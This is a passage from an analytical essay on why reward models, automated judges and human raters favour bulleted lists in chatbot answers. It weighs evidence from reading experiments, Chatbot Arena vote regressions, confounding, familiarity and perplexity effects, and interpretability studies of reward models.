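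The closest test of breaking up prose is *Establishing coherence in schoolbook texts* (van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and Sanders, 2014). Dutch students read history texts with or without connecting words such as "because" and "so". The sentences either ran continuously or each began on a new line. All the students were better at questions that required them to link neighbouring sentences when the texts included the connecting words.

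The students also did sorting tasks, which tested their grasp of the whole text. Those on the pre-vocational track did better with the connecting words, whatever the layout. Pre-university students could manage without them as long as the text ran on continuously. These stronger readers could supply a missing "because" themselves, but apparently less well when new lines separated the sentences. This shows that one layout can suit some readers and not others, but it is only suggestive about bullets, which change a text more than new lines do.

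#### An argument without its "because"

Suppose someone asks whether to replace an old boiler, and gets this answer:

> I'd replace the boiler this summer, because the heat exchanger will probably fail next winter. The manufacturer no longer makes that part, so you would need a whole new boiler, and in winter you could wait weeks for an installer.

A chatbot might turn the same advice into this:

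> **Reasons to replace it this summer**
>
> - The heat exchanger will probably fail next winter
> - The manufacturer no longer makes the part
> - Installers have long waiting lists in winter

The list keeps all the facts, but the paragraph also shows that each depends on the others. If the owner finds a spare heat exchanger online, there is no longer any hurry, because a failure next winter would mean a quick repair. Someone who has read only the list could easily cross out the middle bullet and conclude that two good reasons remain.

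The mistake can be large. Suppose each of the three claims has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. If the argument needs all of them, the chance that it holds is 0.8³, about 51%. If any one of them is enough to justify a new boiler, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2³, about 99%. The list doesn't show which case applies to the owner.

People and chatbots tend to leave out the connections between points when they write lists, but good lists can include them. A writer can use "because" inside a bullet, or add a line saying that the points depend on one another. A test that compares the same wording with and without list formatting misses this problem, so it makes lists look more harmless than the ones chatbots write from scratch.

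### Testing whether the reward is earned

If the defence of lists is that they help people, a formatting reward is earned to the extent that readers of the formatted version do better at the task the answer serves. In the boiler example, researchers could test this by giving some owners the paragraph and others the list, then asking both groups what they would do if a spare part turned up. Each owner would see only one version and wouldn't rate it, so neither a liking for bullets nor the contrast between the two layouts could directly affect the result.

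The result can be put on the same scale as a reward model's bonus, at least roughly. Let d be the share of list readers who succeed minus the share of prose readers who succeed. Pick one reader from each group at random. If only one of them succeeded, that reader's version wins, and if both succeeded or both failed, toss a coin. The list then wins with probability (1 + d)/2, and the Bradley–Terry bonus that would produce this win rate is

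b = ln((1 + d) / (1 − d)).

If 80% of list readers succeed and 70% of prose readers do, d is 0.1 and the earned bonus is about 0.20. The other 0.44 or so of the 0.64 bonus estimated from the Skywork pairs would be unjustified. To earn the full 0.64, lists would have to raise the success rate by about 31 percentage points, for example from 55% to 86%.

These figures depend on settling ties by coin toss. If researchers threw out the ties instead, the same 80% and 70% would give a bonus of 0.54, not far below 0.64. Anyone using the test seriously would have to handle ties the same way the preference labels do, and would probably want to measure time too, since readers also benefit from getting the right answer faster.

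What counts as doing better depends on the request. These are guesses about where lists would pass, based on the experiments above and on what each task requires:

| Request | What doing better would mean | Likely effect of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for resetting a router | Fewer steps missed or done out of order | Helps, especially with numbers |
| A comparison of three phone plans | Choosing the cheapest plan for one's own use | Helps, though a table may be better still |
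| Opening hours for several museums | Finding the right one quickly | Helps |
| Why a court ruled as it did | Predicting the ruling if one fact changed | Harms, if the reasons depend on each other |
| Whether to accept a job | Knowing which consideration should decide it | Harms, if it makes them all look equal |
| Comfort after a death | Feeling understood | Probably harms |

Tasks don't divide as neatly as the table suggests. An explanation may contain parallel causes, and advice may end in steps. Explanation is also the task where lists were clearly associated with winning votes on Compar:IA, so it would be a good one to test first. If voters favour bulleted explanations but readers understand them no better, that part of the reward is unjustified.

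Someone might object that the test ignores enjoyment, and that a chatbot may as well provide lists if people like them and aren't harmed by them. That seems right for a poem or a chat about football, where liking the answer is close to being the task. The argument is weaker for medical instructions, because someone can be pleased with an answer and still get the dose wrong. The last row of the table is a harder case. Researchers could ask bereaved people whether an answer made them feel understood, but that is another rating, with some of the problems that a performance test is supposed to avoid.

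### What developers ask for

Anthropic publishes its view of when lists help in the system prompts for its Claude chatbot, which are instructions that Claude receives at the start of every conversation. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude not to use lists in reports, documents and explanations unless the person asked for one (*System Prompts*, 2026). Elsewhere, Claude was to use lists unasked only when they were "essential" for expressing the information clearly.

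Anthropic has since relaxed this. By September, its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) allowed lists on request or when the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity", a much weaker requirement than that they be essential. It also dropped the ban on lists in explanations. Claude should still never use bullets to decline a task, because the extra care of writing prose makes the refusal easier to take, and it should avoid formatting altogether in friendly, personal or emotional chats, where it would sound too formal. An older wording in Anthropic's *System Prompts* had also excluded lists from "advice-driven conversations" unless the person wanted one.

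Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from 9 November, reduces the earlier advice on when to use lists to a single sentence about requests and clarity. This rule resembles a test of whether lists help the reader, but Claude has to guess at clarity, while an experiment would measure it.

The stricter rule may have backfired. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the prompts for Fable 5 and its successor, and complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets". Breunig means that they pack curt points into dense paragraphs, and partly blames a prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. This is one user's impression, but it fits the boiler example. Deleting the bullet symbols from that list would remove the white space without restoring the missing "because".

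OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a section of default formatting guidance aimed at "clarity and usability". In May 2026, OpenAI said in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". On 29 October, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the copy of its announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

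None of this measures what helps readers. The companies can see how people respond to their chatbots, but they also care about tone and keeping customers. Still, a company has little reason to promise fewer bullets unless it thinks its chatbot had been using too many, which counts against the view that lists earned all of their reward. As the written rules get shorter, the choice between a list and a paragraph probably depends more on what the model learned in training.

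## The view that training and automated judging create the preference

A reward model could come to favour lists even if every preference label were a sound judgement of content alone. The preference could arise from how the model learned from those labels, or from the language model it was built on. An automated judge could develop the same preference during its own training.

The simplest way for this to happen is confounding: lists turn up more often in answers that win for other reasons.

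### Lists as a sign of the better writer

Suppose a developer gathers labels by comparing a strong chatbot with a weak one. The strong one uses lists in 70% of its answers and the weak one in 40%. Raters choose the strong one's answer 70% of the time, whatever the format. Pairs with two lists or none reveal nothing about lists, which leaves these:

| Pair | Share of all pairs | How often the list wins |
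|---|---|---|
| Strong chatbot's list, weak chatbot's prose | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 70% |
| Weak chatbot's list, strong chatbot's prose | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 30% |

Exactly one response is a list in 0.54 of all pairs, and the list wins in 0.42 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.330 of all pairs. The list therefore wins 61% of the pairs that contain exactly one, although format had no effect on anyone's choice. A reward model given only the format would fit these labels best by adding about 0.45 to the score of a list.

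Real reward models also process the content, and one that always identified the stronger chatbot's answer would gain nothing from using the list as a clue. But suppose a model identifies that answer only 80% of the time. When both answers have the same format, the one it classifies as weaker wins 38% of the time. When that answer is a list and the other is prose, it wins 49% of the time. The list still helps predict the winner, so training gives it some weight. If this causes the bonus for lists, the bonus should shrink as reward models get better at judging content.

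Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that shortcuts do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The bonus for lists could fail in this way. If the weak chatbot starts using lists in 95% of its answers while the strong one stays at 70%, an answer with a list beats one in prose only 34% of the time. A reward model that still adds 0.45 for the list then usually helps the worse answer.

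Testing the reward model on more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because those labels contain the same pattern. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a similar failure in three simulated robot tasks. The learned rewards predicted preferences accurately, but robots trained on them performed badly, and more preference data didn't fix the problem.

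Chatbots differ enough in their formatting to make the example realistic. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers predicted which model had written an answer from its markdown elements alone. Their accuracy was 73.1% in one group of models, 77.7% in another and 38.5% in a third. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item and add headings, while Claude kept to plain numbering and bullets. A reward model could use habits like these to recognise a strong model's answers.

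Length can strengthen the pattern. Suppose the list is the longer answer in 75% of the pairs that contain exactly one list, whichever chatbot wrote it. Suppose also that raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time when the writers are equally good, perhaps because it covers more. Adding the two effects on the Bradley–Terry scale raises the list's win rate from 61% to about 65%, very close to the 65.5% in the Skywork pairs. The inputs are invented, so the match shows only that confounding could produce a figure of that size even if no rater liked lists.

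#### Separating the list from the writer

More labels help only if they contain the right comparisons. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that one condition for learning a feature's effect from observed choices is that every combination of the relevant features can occur. If the strong chatbot always used lists and the weak one never did, lists would win 70% of the time, and no number of further labels could show whether the lists or the chatbot's other qualities were responsible.

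In the example above, every combination occurs, so a developer could compare two answers from the same chatbot, one with a list and one without. The list would win half the time, and the apparent preference would disappear. Real data would be messier, because a chatbot may use lists when an answer has more content.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point to a problem that arises when people judge answers to their own prompts. Medical experts may ask niche questions and like the jargon in the answers they get. Similarly, programmers on a site such as Chatbot Arena might ask for installation steps and vote for answers with numbered lists. If a reward model then gave lists the same bonus in answers about grief, it would be applying a real preference to people who may not share it.

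*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) both use causal models that assume features such as length, style or formatting correlate with the labels but don't affect an answer's true quality. That assumption may be a sensible basis for designing a correction, but it isn't evidence that the reward for formatting is unjustified, since a list can make an answer more useful.

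### Text that a model finds familiar

Judges might also favour lists because they have seen so many of them. Researchers often measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)),

where n is the number of tokens. Human labels lean towards predictable text, according to *Verbalized Sampling*, but several studies suggest that automated judges lean further.

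*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared GPT-4's scores for summaries with those of experts. The summaries that GPT-4 scored highly had lower perplexity than those the experts scored highly. GPT-4 also tended to give lower scores when the article being summarised was harder to predict, although that is not a flaw in the summary. The experts' scores showed no such pattern.

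Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found something similar in conversations from Chatbot Arena. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's votes. Four of the six judges in the main comparison favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not one of the answers was their own. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later also favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did.

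Reward models show a trace of the same effect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then replaced "greatest" with "best" and "worst". Common English words scored higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst".

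Common words also tend to be more positive, which could explain the first two results. When Christian and colleagues allowed for that, the effect remained in five models for "greatest" and only two for "best", but it appeared in eight for "worst". They suggest that word frequencies learned in pretraining affect the reward. These tests used one-word answers, though, so the results may not extend to bulleted ones.

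#### Whether lists are familiar

Familiarity can explain the bonus only if lists are more predictable than prose, as they plausibly are for a judge trained on many chatbot answers. But not all chatbots write in lists now. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) collected about 10,000 words from each of twelve chat models without restricting their format, and GPT-5.4 used no headings, bullets, numbered lists or bold type. If newer judges learn from plainer answers, familiarity should gradually shift their preference towards prose.

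Perplexity can also make a list look more familiar than its content is, because after two bullets, a third is easy to predict. If 100 tokens of content have an average log-probability of −1, adding 15 list markers that average −0.1 raises the average for the whole text to about −0.88. This lowers its perplexity by 11%, although the content is no easier to predict. Researchers measuring how familiar a list's content is to a judge should leave the markers out of the average.

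#### How much familiarity explains

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in its writer's family than from other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge per token. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%.

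They describe that drop without claiming that predictability caused the favouritism. Their measure of stylistic similarity also didn't measure markdown or lists separately, so shared formatting habits could explain some of the effect.

Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the story:

- In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which had a judge compare answers in different languages, perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4. That corresponds to roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.
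- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' treatment of their own and other models' answers at similar perplexity. Among the most predictable answers, favouritism persisted on a coding benchmark but nearly disappeared on a health one.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges changed their scores when researchers changed only the stated author. Familiarity can't explain that, because the text stayed the same.

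None of these studies compared a list with the same content in prose. They make it plausible that a judge would favour a familiar format, but they don't show whether familiarity accounts for much of the bonus.

### What changes during training

If training teaches a model to write in a certain style, it might also teach the model to reward that style as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this with very short stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In both families, the base model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

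Every copy wrote stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and then fitted

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length),

where p is the probability that the judge picks a given story, and surprise is the average negative log-probability per token. A judge with a taste for predictable stories would have a negative b, and if training created that taste, b would become more negative from stage to stage.

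The stories became more predictable after training. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than their base model's, as measured by the other family's base model, and stories from the trained Zephyr models were about 24% to 25% less surprising. But when judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point on the central estimate. With only ten prompts, a larger increase is possible, but the upper bound was about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

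When judges were asked which story was better, training made length matter more, but in opposite directions for the two model families. Zephyr's judges increasingly favoured longer stories, with c rising from 0.071 in the base model to 0.175 after preference training. If the logarithms are natural, a story twice as long as its rival gained about 5 points before training and 12 after. OLMo-2's judges moved further towards shorter stories, with c going from −0.069 to −0.158. Training pushed both families towards longer stories only when the question was which story was more creative. A length limit cut some stories off, so part of the effect may be a reaction to missing endings.

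Training can evidently give a judge a strong preference that nobody intended. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether judges could tell a story from the same words in random order. When asked which text was more creative, Zephyr's base model chose the real story 88% of the time. After training to imitate example answers, it chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. It did not show this preference when asked which text was better, so a small change in the question can hide the problem.

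The study tested stories, not lists. It counts against the idea that a judge automatically prefers whatever it was trained to write, at least for models of this size. But it supports the broader claim that training can change how much surface features influence a judge.

Researchers could use the same released copies to test where a preference for lists comes from, by showing each one matched pairs of lists and prose. A preference already present in the base model would point to pretraining. If it first appeared after the model was trained to imitate example answers, the formatting of those examples would be the likely source. If it appeared only after preference training, the likely source would be the labels.

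### Formatting inside the models

Some researchers have looked for the preference in a model's internal activity. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many features that ideally each respond to one thing. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. Then they looked for features that were consistently more active when a reward model processed the markdown version. One of these features responded to the asterisks that mark bold type.

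Next, they switched off the ten strongest of these features in each of six reward models and ran the models on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell by 5.1 points when the better answer had it, presumably because the models had lost a shortcut that had led them to the right answer. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell by only about 1 point. Formatting signals therefore affected the scores directly, beyond any difference in content.

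Sun and colleagues took their features from the pretrained Llama model beneath all six reward models, so that model could already recognise markdown. They conclude that the bias comes from these shared representations and not from the training of particular reward models. But a model can recognise a bullet point without rewarding it. When the researchers switched off the same set of features in several models, accuracy in the hard setting rose by 28.4 points in the Tülu 3 reward model and by only 1.3 in another. Both descend from the same pretrained model, so later training must have determined how much those features affected the scores.

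They also searched only the first ten layers, because the tool reproduced activity in later layers poorly. Preferences may well form in those later layers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how judges reacted to seven cues, including wordiness and claims about what other reviewers thought, and found that the signs of bias grew clearer in later layers. For three of the cues, pushing a judge's internal activity in a particular direction made it score a normal answer as if the answer contained the cue, and pushing the opposite way largely removed the bias. A push of equal size in a random direction had less than a tenth of the effect.

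None of the seven cues was a list. The method shows how to change a biased score but not where the bias came from, because a preference copied accurately from human labels would also have to be somewhere in the model's activity.

Xu and colleagues found that judges punished unfavourable cues much more than they rewarded favourable ones. If formatting works the same way, a list's advantage could be mostly a penalty for plain prose. The difference wouldn't change which answer a judge prefers when comparing two, but it would change the scores when the judge rates each answer alone.

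### What reward models inherit

A reward model starts as a language model, and it may keep some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and preference data. They then used the models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love".

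The gap was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In other runs, around 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference, though reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after the same number. The pretrained models already had the same leanings, so the preference data can't have created them.

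This is strong evidence that reward models can inherit preferences, but it concerns values, and only a side result touches on formatting. Christian and colleagues compared how likely the chat versions of a small Llama and a small Gemma were to give each possible one-word answer. The token that Gemma favoured most over Llama was the marker for bold type. Starting models therefore differ in their formatting habits, but nobody seems to have tested whether reward models built on them inherit those habits as preferences.

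*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models inherit a more general preference from their starting models. On answers from eight chatbots to 977 prompts, each group of reward models built on the same starting model slightly preferred answers from that model or a close relative. The preference remained when the reward models were separated by training data. Formatting could be part of this preference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

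They also trained reward models from both the base and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same mix of preference data. Sun and colleagues later tested one of each on RM-Bench. The reward model built from the base version was 34.5 points more accurate when style favoured the right answer than when it favoured the wrong one. The gap was 46.9 points for the one built from the chat version. The second reward model seems to rely more on style, and the preference labels can't explain the difference because both models were trained on the same ones.

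That is only one pair of models, their training settings may have differed, and RM-Bench varies length as well as markdown. The extra reliance on style could also come from people. Chat models usually go through preference training before becoming reward models, so a preference for lists that looks inherited may have come from an earlier group of raters.

### Evidence that would count against this view

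The view would be hard to defend if people favoured the list in matched pairs as strongly as reward models and automated judges do. Each proposed source of the preference also leads to its own predictions.

If confounding is responsible, lists should win much less often when both answers come from the same chatbot. Developers who record which model wrote each answer could check this without collecting new labels. If familiarity is responsible, a judge should lose most of its preference when it finds the list and the prose equally predictable, and judges trained on plainer answers should favour lists less. If inheritance is responsible, reward models trained on the same labels but built from different starting models should give lists different bonuses.

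If balancing the labels so that lists win as often as they lose made the bonus for lists disappear, that wouldn't show that raters had liked lists. Balancing would also remove a bonus that came entirely from strong chatbots' habit of using lists.

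## Whether people favour lists for the format itself

If people hardly cared about lists when the wording and length stayed the same, their taste for the format could not explain much of reward models' preference for lists. Researchers have run experiments that changed a text's numbering or layout and kept its content, but the texts were letters and flyers, not chatbot answers. There are many votes on chatbot answers, but the two answers in each vote usually differ in much more than their format.

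### Numbered reasons in a refusal letter

Janssen and Jansen recruited the 265 readers of their refusal letters in public places, such as commuter trains. They asked each person to imagine that an insurer had refused to pay for a laptop stolen in Sri Lanka, and to read the insurer's letter. Every letter gave four reasons. Half the letters gave strong reasons, such as that the customer had claimed more than a year late and that the policy covered only the EU. The rest gave weak ones, such as that the customer had already made three claims that year and that nobody had witnessed the theft.

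Numbers could appear in the introduction, before each reason, in both places or in neither. The reasons always appeared in one ordinary paragraph. There were eight versions, with roughly 33 readers each.

Readers then rated the letter by responding to statements on seven-point scales. Ten of the statements measured persuasiveness, including "I abide by this decision". Janssen and Jansen tested several explanations for why letters with numbers in both places were more persuasive.

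One possible explanation was that readers used a crude heuristic and assumed that more reasons make a better case. If so, noticing that there were four reasons should have been enough to persuade them. But readers who noticed the number tended to be more persuaded only when they also remembered what the reasons were. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, a second reason made a refusal more persuasive and a third added nothing, which is also evidence against the heuristic.

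Memory was a slightly better explanation. Readers of fully numbered letters were slightly more aware of how many reasons there were, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Readers who knew the number remembered more of the reasons, and those who remembered more were more persuaded. This whole chain added only about 0.01 points to persuasiveness, and the measured routes left 0.34 points of the effect unexplained.

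Janssen and Jansen tentatively suggest that readers appreciate being guided through a text and take the numbers as a sign that the writer has thought the case through. If so, readers are judging by appearance, as the fluency view predicts. The view also predicts that numbers help weak letters as much as strong ones, and the study found no reliable difference between the two in how numbers affected persuasiveness.

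Readers' ratings of how much they liked the writer, however, are evidence against a preference for the format itself. Full numbering raised liking from 3.9 to 4.8 when the reasons were strong, but made almost no difference when they were weak (3.8 with it, 3.9 without). If readers had merely enjoyed an easy text, numbering should have raised liking in both cases. It seems to have made them pay attention to whether the reasons were good.

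So the experiment gives the fluency view mixed support. It didn't measure how easy the letters felt or how long people spent on them, so it can't show that ease was the cause. One of the ten persuasiveness statements also asked whether the writer had put the refusal in an orderly way. A numbered letter is more orderly, so a higher rating on that statement is justified. But this can't explain the whole increase, because if the score is a plain average of the ten ratings, that one rating would have had to rise by 3.4 points to produce the full 0.34.

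#### Half-finished structure

Readers thought letters that used numbers in only one of the two places were less well written than letters that were fully numbered or fully plain. They also saw less empathy in the writer and found the refusal less convincing. This route accounted for 0.24 points, far more than the route through memory.

This matters for anyone who makes matched pairs by stripping the markup from a chatbot's answer. If the answer says "follow these four steps" and the stripping removes the numbers, the plain version has this kind of half-finished structure. People might then choose the list because the prose is a damaged list, a problem that a writer who started in prose would have avoided.

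#### From numbers to bullets

The insurance letters had no bullets, so they test signposting in words. The closest test of bullets with ordinary readers is the set of five experiments with flyers, letters and recipes, where bullets improved readers' opinion of the text in only two. This suggests people can like the format for itself, but it doesn't show that they reliably do. The experiments also used only printed texts with a practical purpose, where readers are used to seeing lists.

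### How Chatbot Arena separates style from strength

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model: each chatbot gets a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts who wins a vote. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the team behind the site added four features of the answers themselves: length, and the numbers of headings, list elements and bold passages. The prediction becomes

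P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where β is a chatbot's strength, z measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, and γ is how much that feature counts. The regression estimates the strengths and the γs together.

Each z starts as a ratio,

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

so that a difference counts for more between short answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the ratio, presumably by dividing by its standard deviation, to make the coefficients comparable.

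When one response has bullets and the other has none, this ratio is 1, its highest possible value, whether there is one bullet or forty. The regression therefore treats light and heavy list formatting as the same advantage over plain prose.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the exercise with newer votes and added emoji and tone. The last column converts their coefficients into the chance of winning for an answer one standard deviation ahead on that feature, when everything else is equal:

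| Feature | 2024, without length | 2024, with length | 2025 | Win rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold type | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

An answer one standard deviation ahead on headings, lists and bold type together would have only a tiny advantage, winning about 51.6% of the time. Going from no list to a list may be a step of more than one standard deviation, but it would have to be about 32 standard deviations to match the 0.64 that a reward model would learn from the Skywork pairs.

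#### How length absorbs the effect of lists

Without length in the regression, the list coefficient in 2024 was 0.111, which gives a win rate of 52.8%. Adding length cut it by 72%. In an ordinary linear regression, leaving length out turns the list coefficient into

γ_list + γ_length × d,

where d is how much longer answers tend to be, in standard deviations, when they are one standard deviation ahead on lists and the other features don't change. The formula is only approximate for votes, but it shows how the numbers fit together. Setting 0.031 + 0.249d equal to 0.111 gives a d of about 0.32. So even a moderate link between lists and length can more than triple the apparent effect of lists.

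The smaller figure is the better measure of whether people like the format itself, since putting the same words in bullets barely changes the word count. But length is a poor proxy for content. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, points out that a full answer to a complicated question needs more words than a superficial one, so the length coefficient combines preferences for length and completeness.

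Controlling for length can also overstate how much people favour the list format itself. Bulleted text tends to leave out connecting words, so of two 300-word answers, the bulleted one may make more points. If voters reward the extra points, the regression attributes that preference to the bullets.

The regression gives each chatbot its own strength, so it estimates the effect of lists mainly from how the same chatbot's formatting changes from prompt to prompt. This is a further difficulty, because those changes aren't random. A chatbot may use a list because its answer covers a lot, or because the user plainly asked for steps.

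#### What happens to the rankings

Even small coefficients can change the rankings on a leaderboard where many chatbots are nearly tied. After controlling for both length and markdown, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when only length was controlled for, to 8th when only markdown was, and to 10th when both were. Its plain style had apparently lost it votes, or was correlated with something else that did.

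The 2025 analysis shows that raw win rates can mislead. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort answers by tone, and very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. In the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029. This contrast is partly due to different units, but very positive answers also tend to come from particular chatbots and to have other attractive features. The coefficient for lists was even smaller, and the one for emoji was close to zero.

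### Other votes on chatbot answers

Caoui, an economist, analysed English-language Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Caoui's statistical model includes each chatbot's strength and the answer's length, readability, tone and formatting, and it allows tastes to vary between people and prompts. For a person with average tastes and an average prompt, about 22 more bulleted items (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning to only 50.7%, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. About nine more numbered items raised it to 51.2%, bold type to 52.3%, and a table to 55.3%.

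Bullets may have a small effect partly because most Arena answers already have some. Between the two periods, the average answer went from 5 bulleted items to 14.5, from 6 bold passages to 18, and from 563 tokens to 995. Voters in 2025 were often choosing between a formatted answer and a more heavily formatted one. They could strongly prefer a list to a paragraph and still not care whether the list has ten bullets or thirty.

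Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes from a more natural setting. People use a chat application as they normally would, and it occasionally lets them choose between an answer from their current chatbot and one from a rival. About 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer, so the results don't come from just a few enthusiasts, though nearly nine in ten participants had a college degree or were studying for one.

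The ranking controls for length, loading time and the total number of markdown elements. Higher values of all three were associated with winning. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI doesn't report a coefficient for markdown, and its single count of elements couldn't separate the effect of lists from that of bold type.

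The clearest sign that people favour formatting comes from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used. Controlling for markdown alone raised both models' scores and moved o3 from 9th to 5th. Controlling for length and loading time as well put o3 back in 9th. Plain text seems to have hurt o3's score, but not by enough to outweigh the other factors.

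Visitors to the French site Compar:IA need no account and receive no payment to vote, and many use the site in schools and universities. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that some visitors may not read both answers before voting, or may choose by length, tone or formatting.

Zilinskas and colleagues put formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure into one model of the French votes and found that many of their effects overlap, which makes any single coefficient hard to interpret. For example, a bulleted answer usually has shorter sentences too, and a regression may assign their shared effect to whichever feature is measured more precisely. In explanations, they found 26.7% higher odds of winning for bold type. That would turn an even contest into a 55.9% chance of winning, about the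 same as the overall effect of length on Chatbot Arena. Averages over all prompts may hide some sizeable preferences.

### Features nobody chose in advance

All these studies measure features that the researchers chose in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the features instead. They converted each answer in a pair into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. For each dataset, they then used a sparse autoencoder to identify 32 recurring differences, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each difference in words, and a regression estimated how each one related to people's choices, with the difference in word count held constant.

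Formatting effects appeared in two datasets, although nobody had asked about formatting. In the Chatbot Arena data, markdown with headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a set of conversations about values, using paragraphs instead of bullets lowered the win rate by 48 points. Each figure is the difference in an answer's win rate between pairs where it has more of the feature and pairs where the other answer does. If the order of the answers makes no difference, a 19-point gap means the formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time, and a 48-point gap means the list beats the paragraphs about 74% of the time.

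The table puts these results beside the regressions on Arena votes. All but the first row hold length constant.

| Votes | What the favoured answer has more of | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena 2024, LMSYS | One standard deviation of lists, length ignored | 52.8% |
| Arena 2024, LMSYS | One standard deviation of lists | 50.8% |
| Arena 2025, Chen and colleagues | One standard deviation of lists | 50.5% |
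| Arena 2024–25, Caoui | About 22 bulleted items | 50.7% |
| Arena, Movva and colleagues | Headings, lists and bold type together | 59.5% |
| Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues | Bullets instead of paragraphs | 74% |

The two estimates at the bottom are much larger partly because they compare clearly different styles, while the others measure one feature of style at a time. Movva and colleagues also left out mathematics, coding and other questions with a correct answer, and style has more influence on which answer people prefer when neither is wrong.

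Another reason is that their regression doesn't include the strength of each chatbot. If strong chatbots use more markdown, some of the 19 points on Arena come from the chatbots' strength rather than the markdown.

One language model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the preference for lists should have disappeared there if lists won only because better chatbots wrote them. Instead, it was stronger than on Arena. This is the best evidence among these votes that people favour lists for the format itself.

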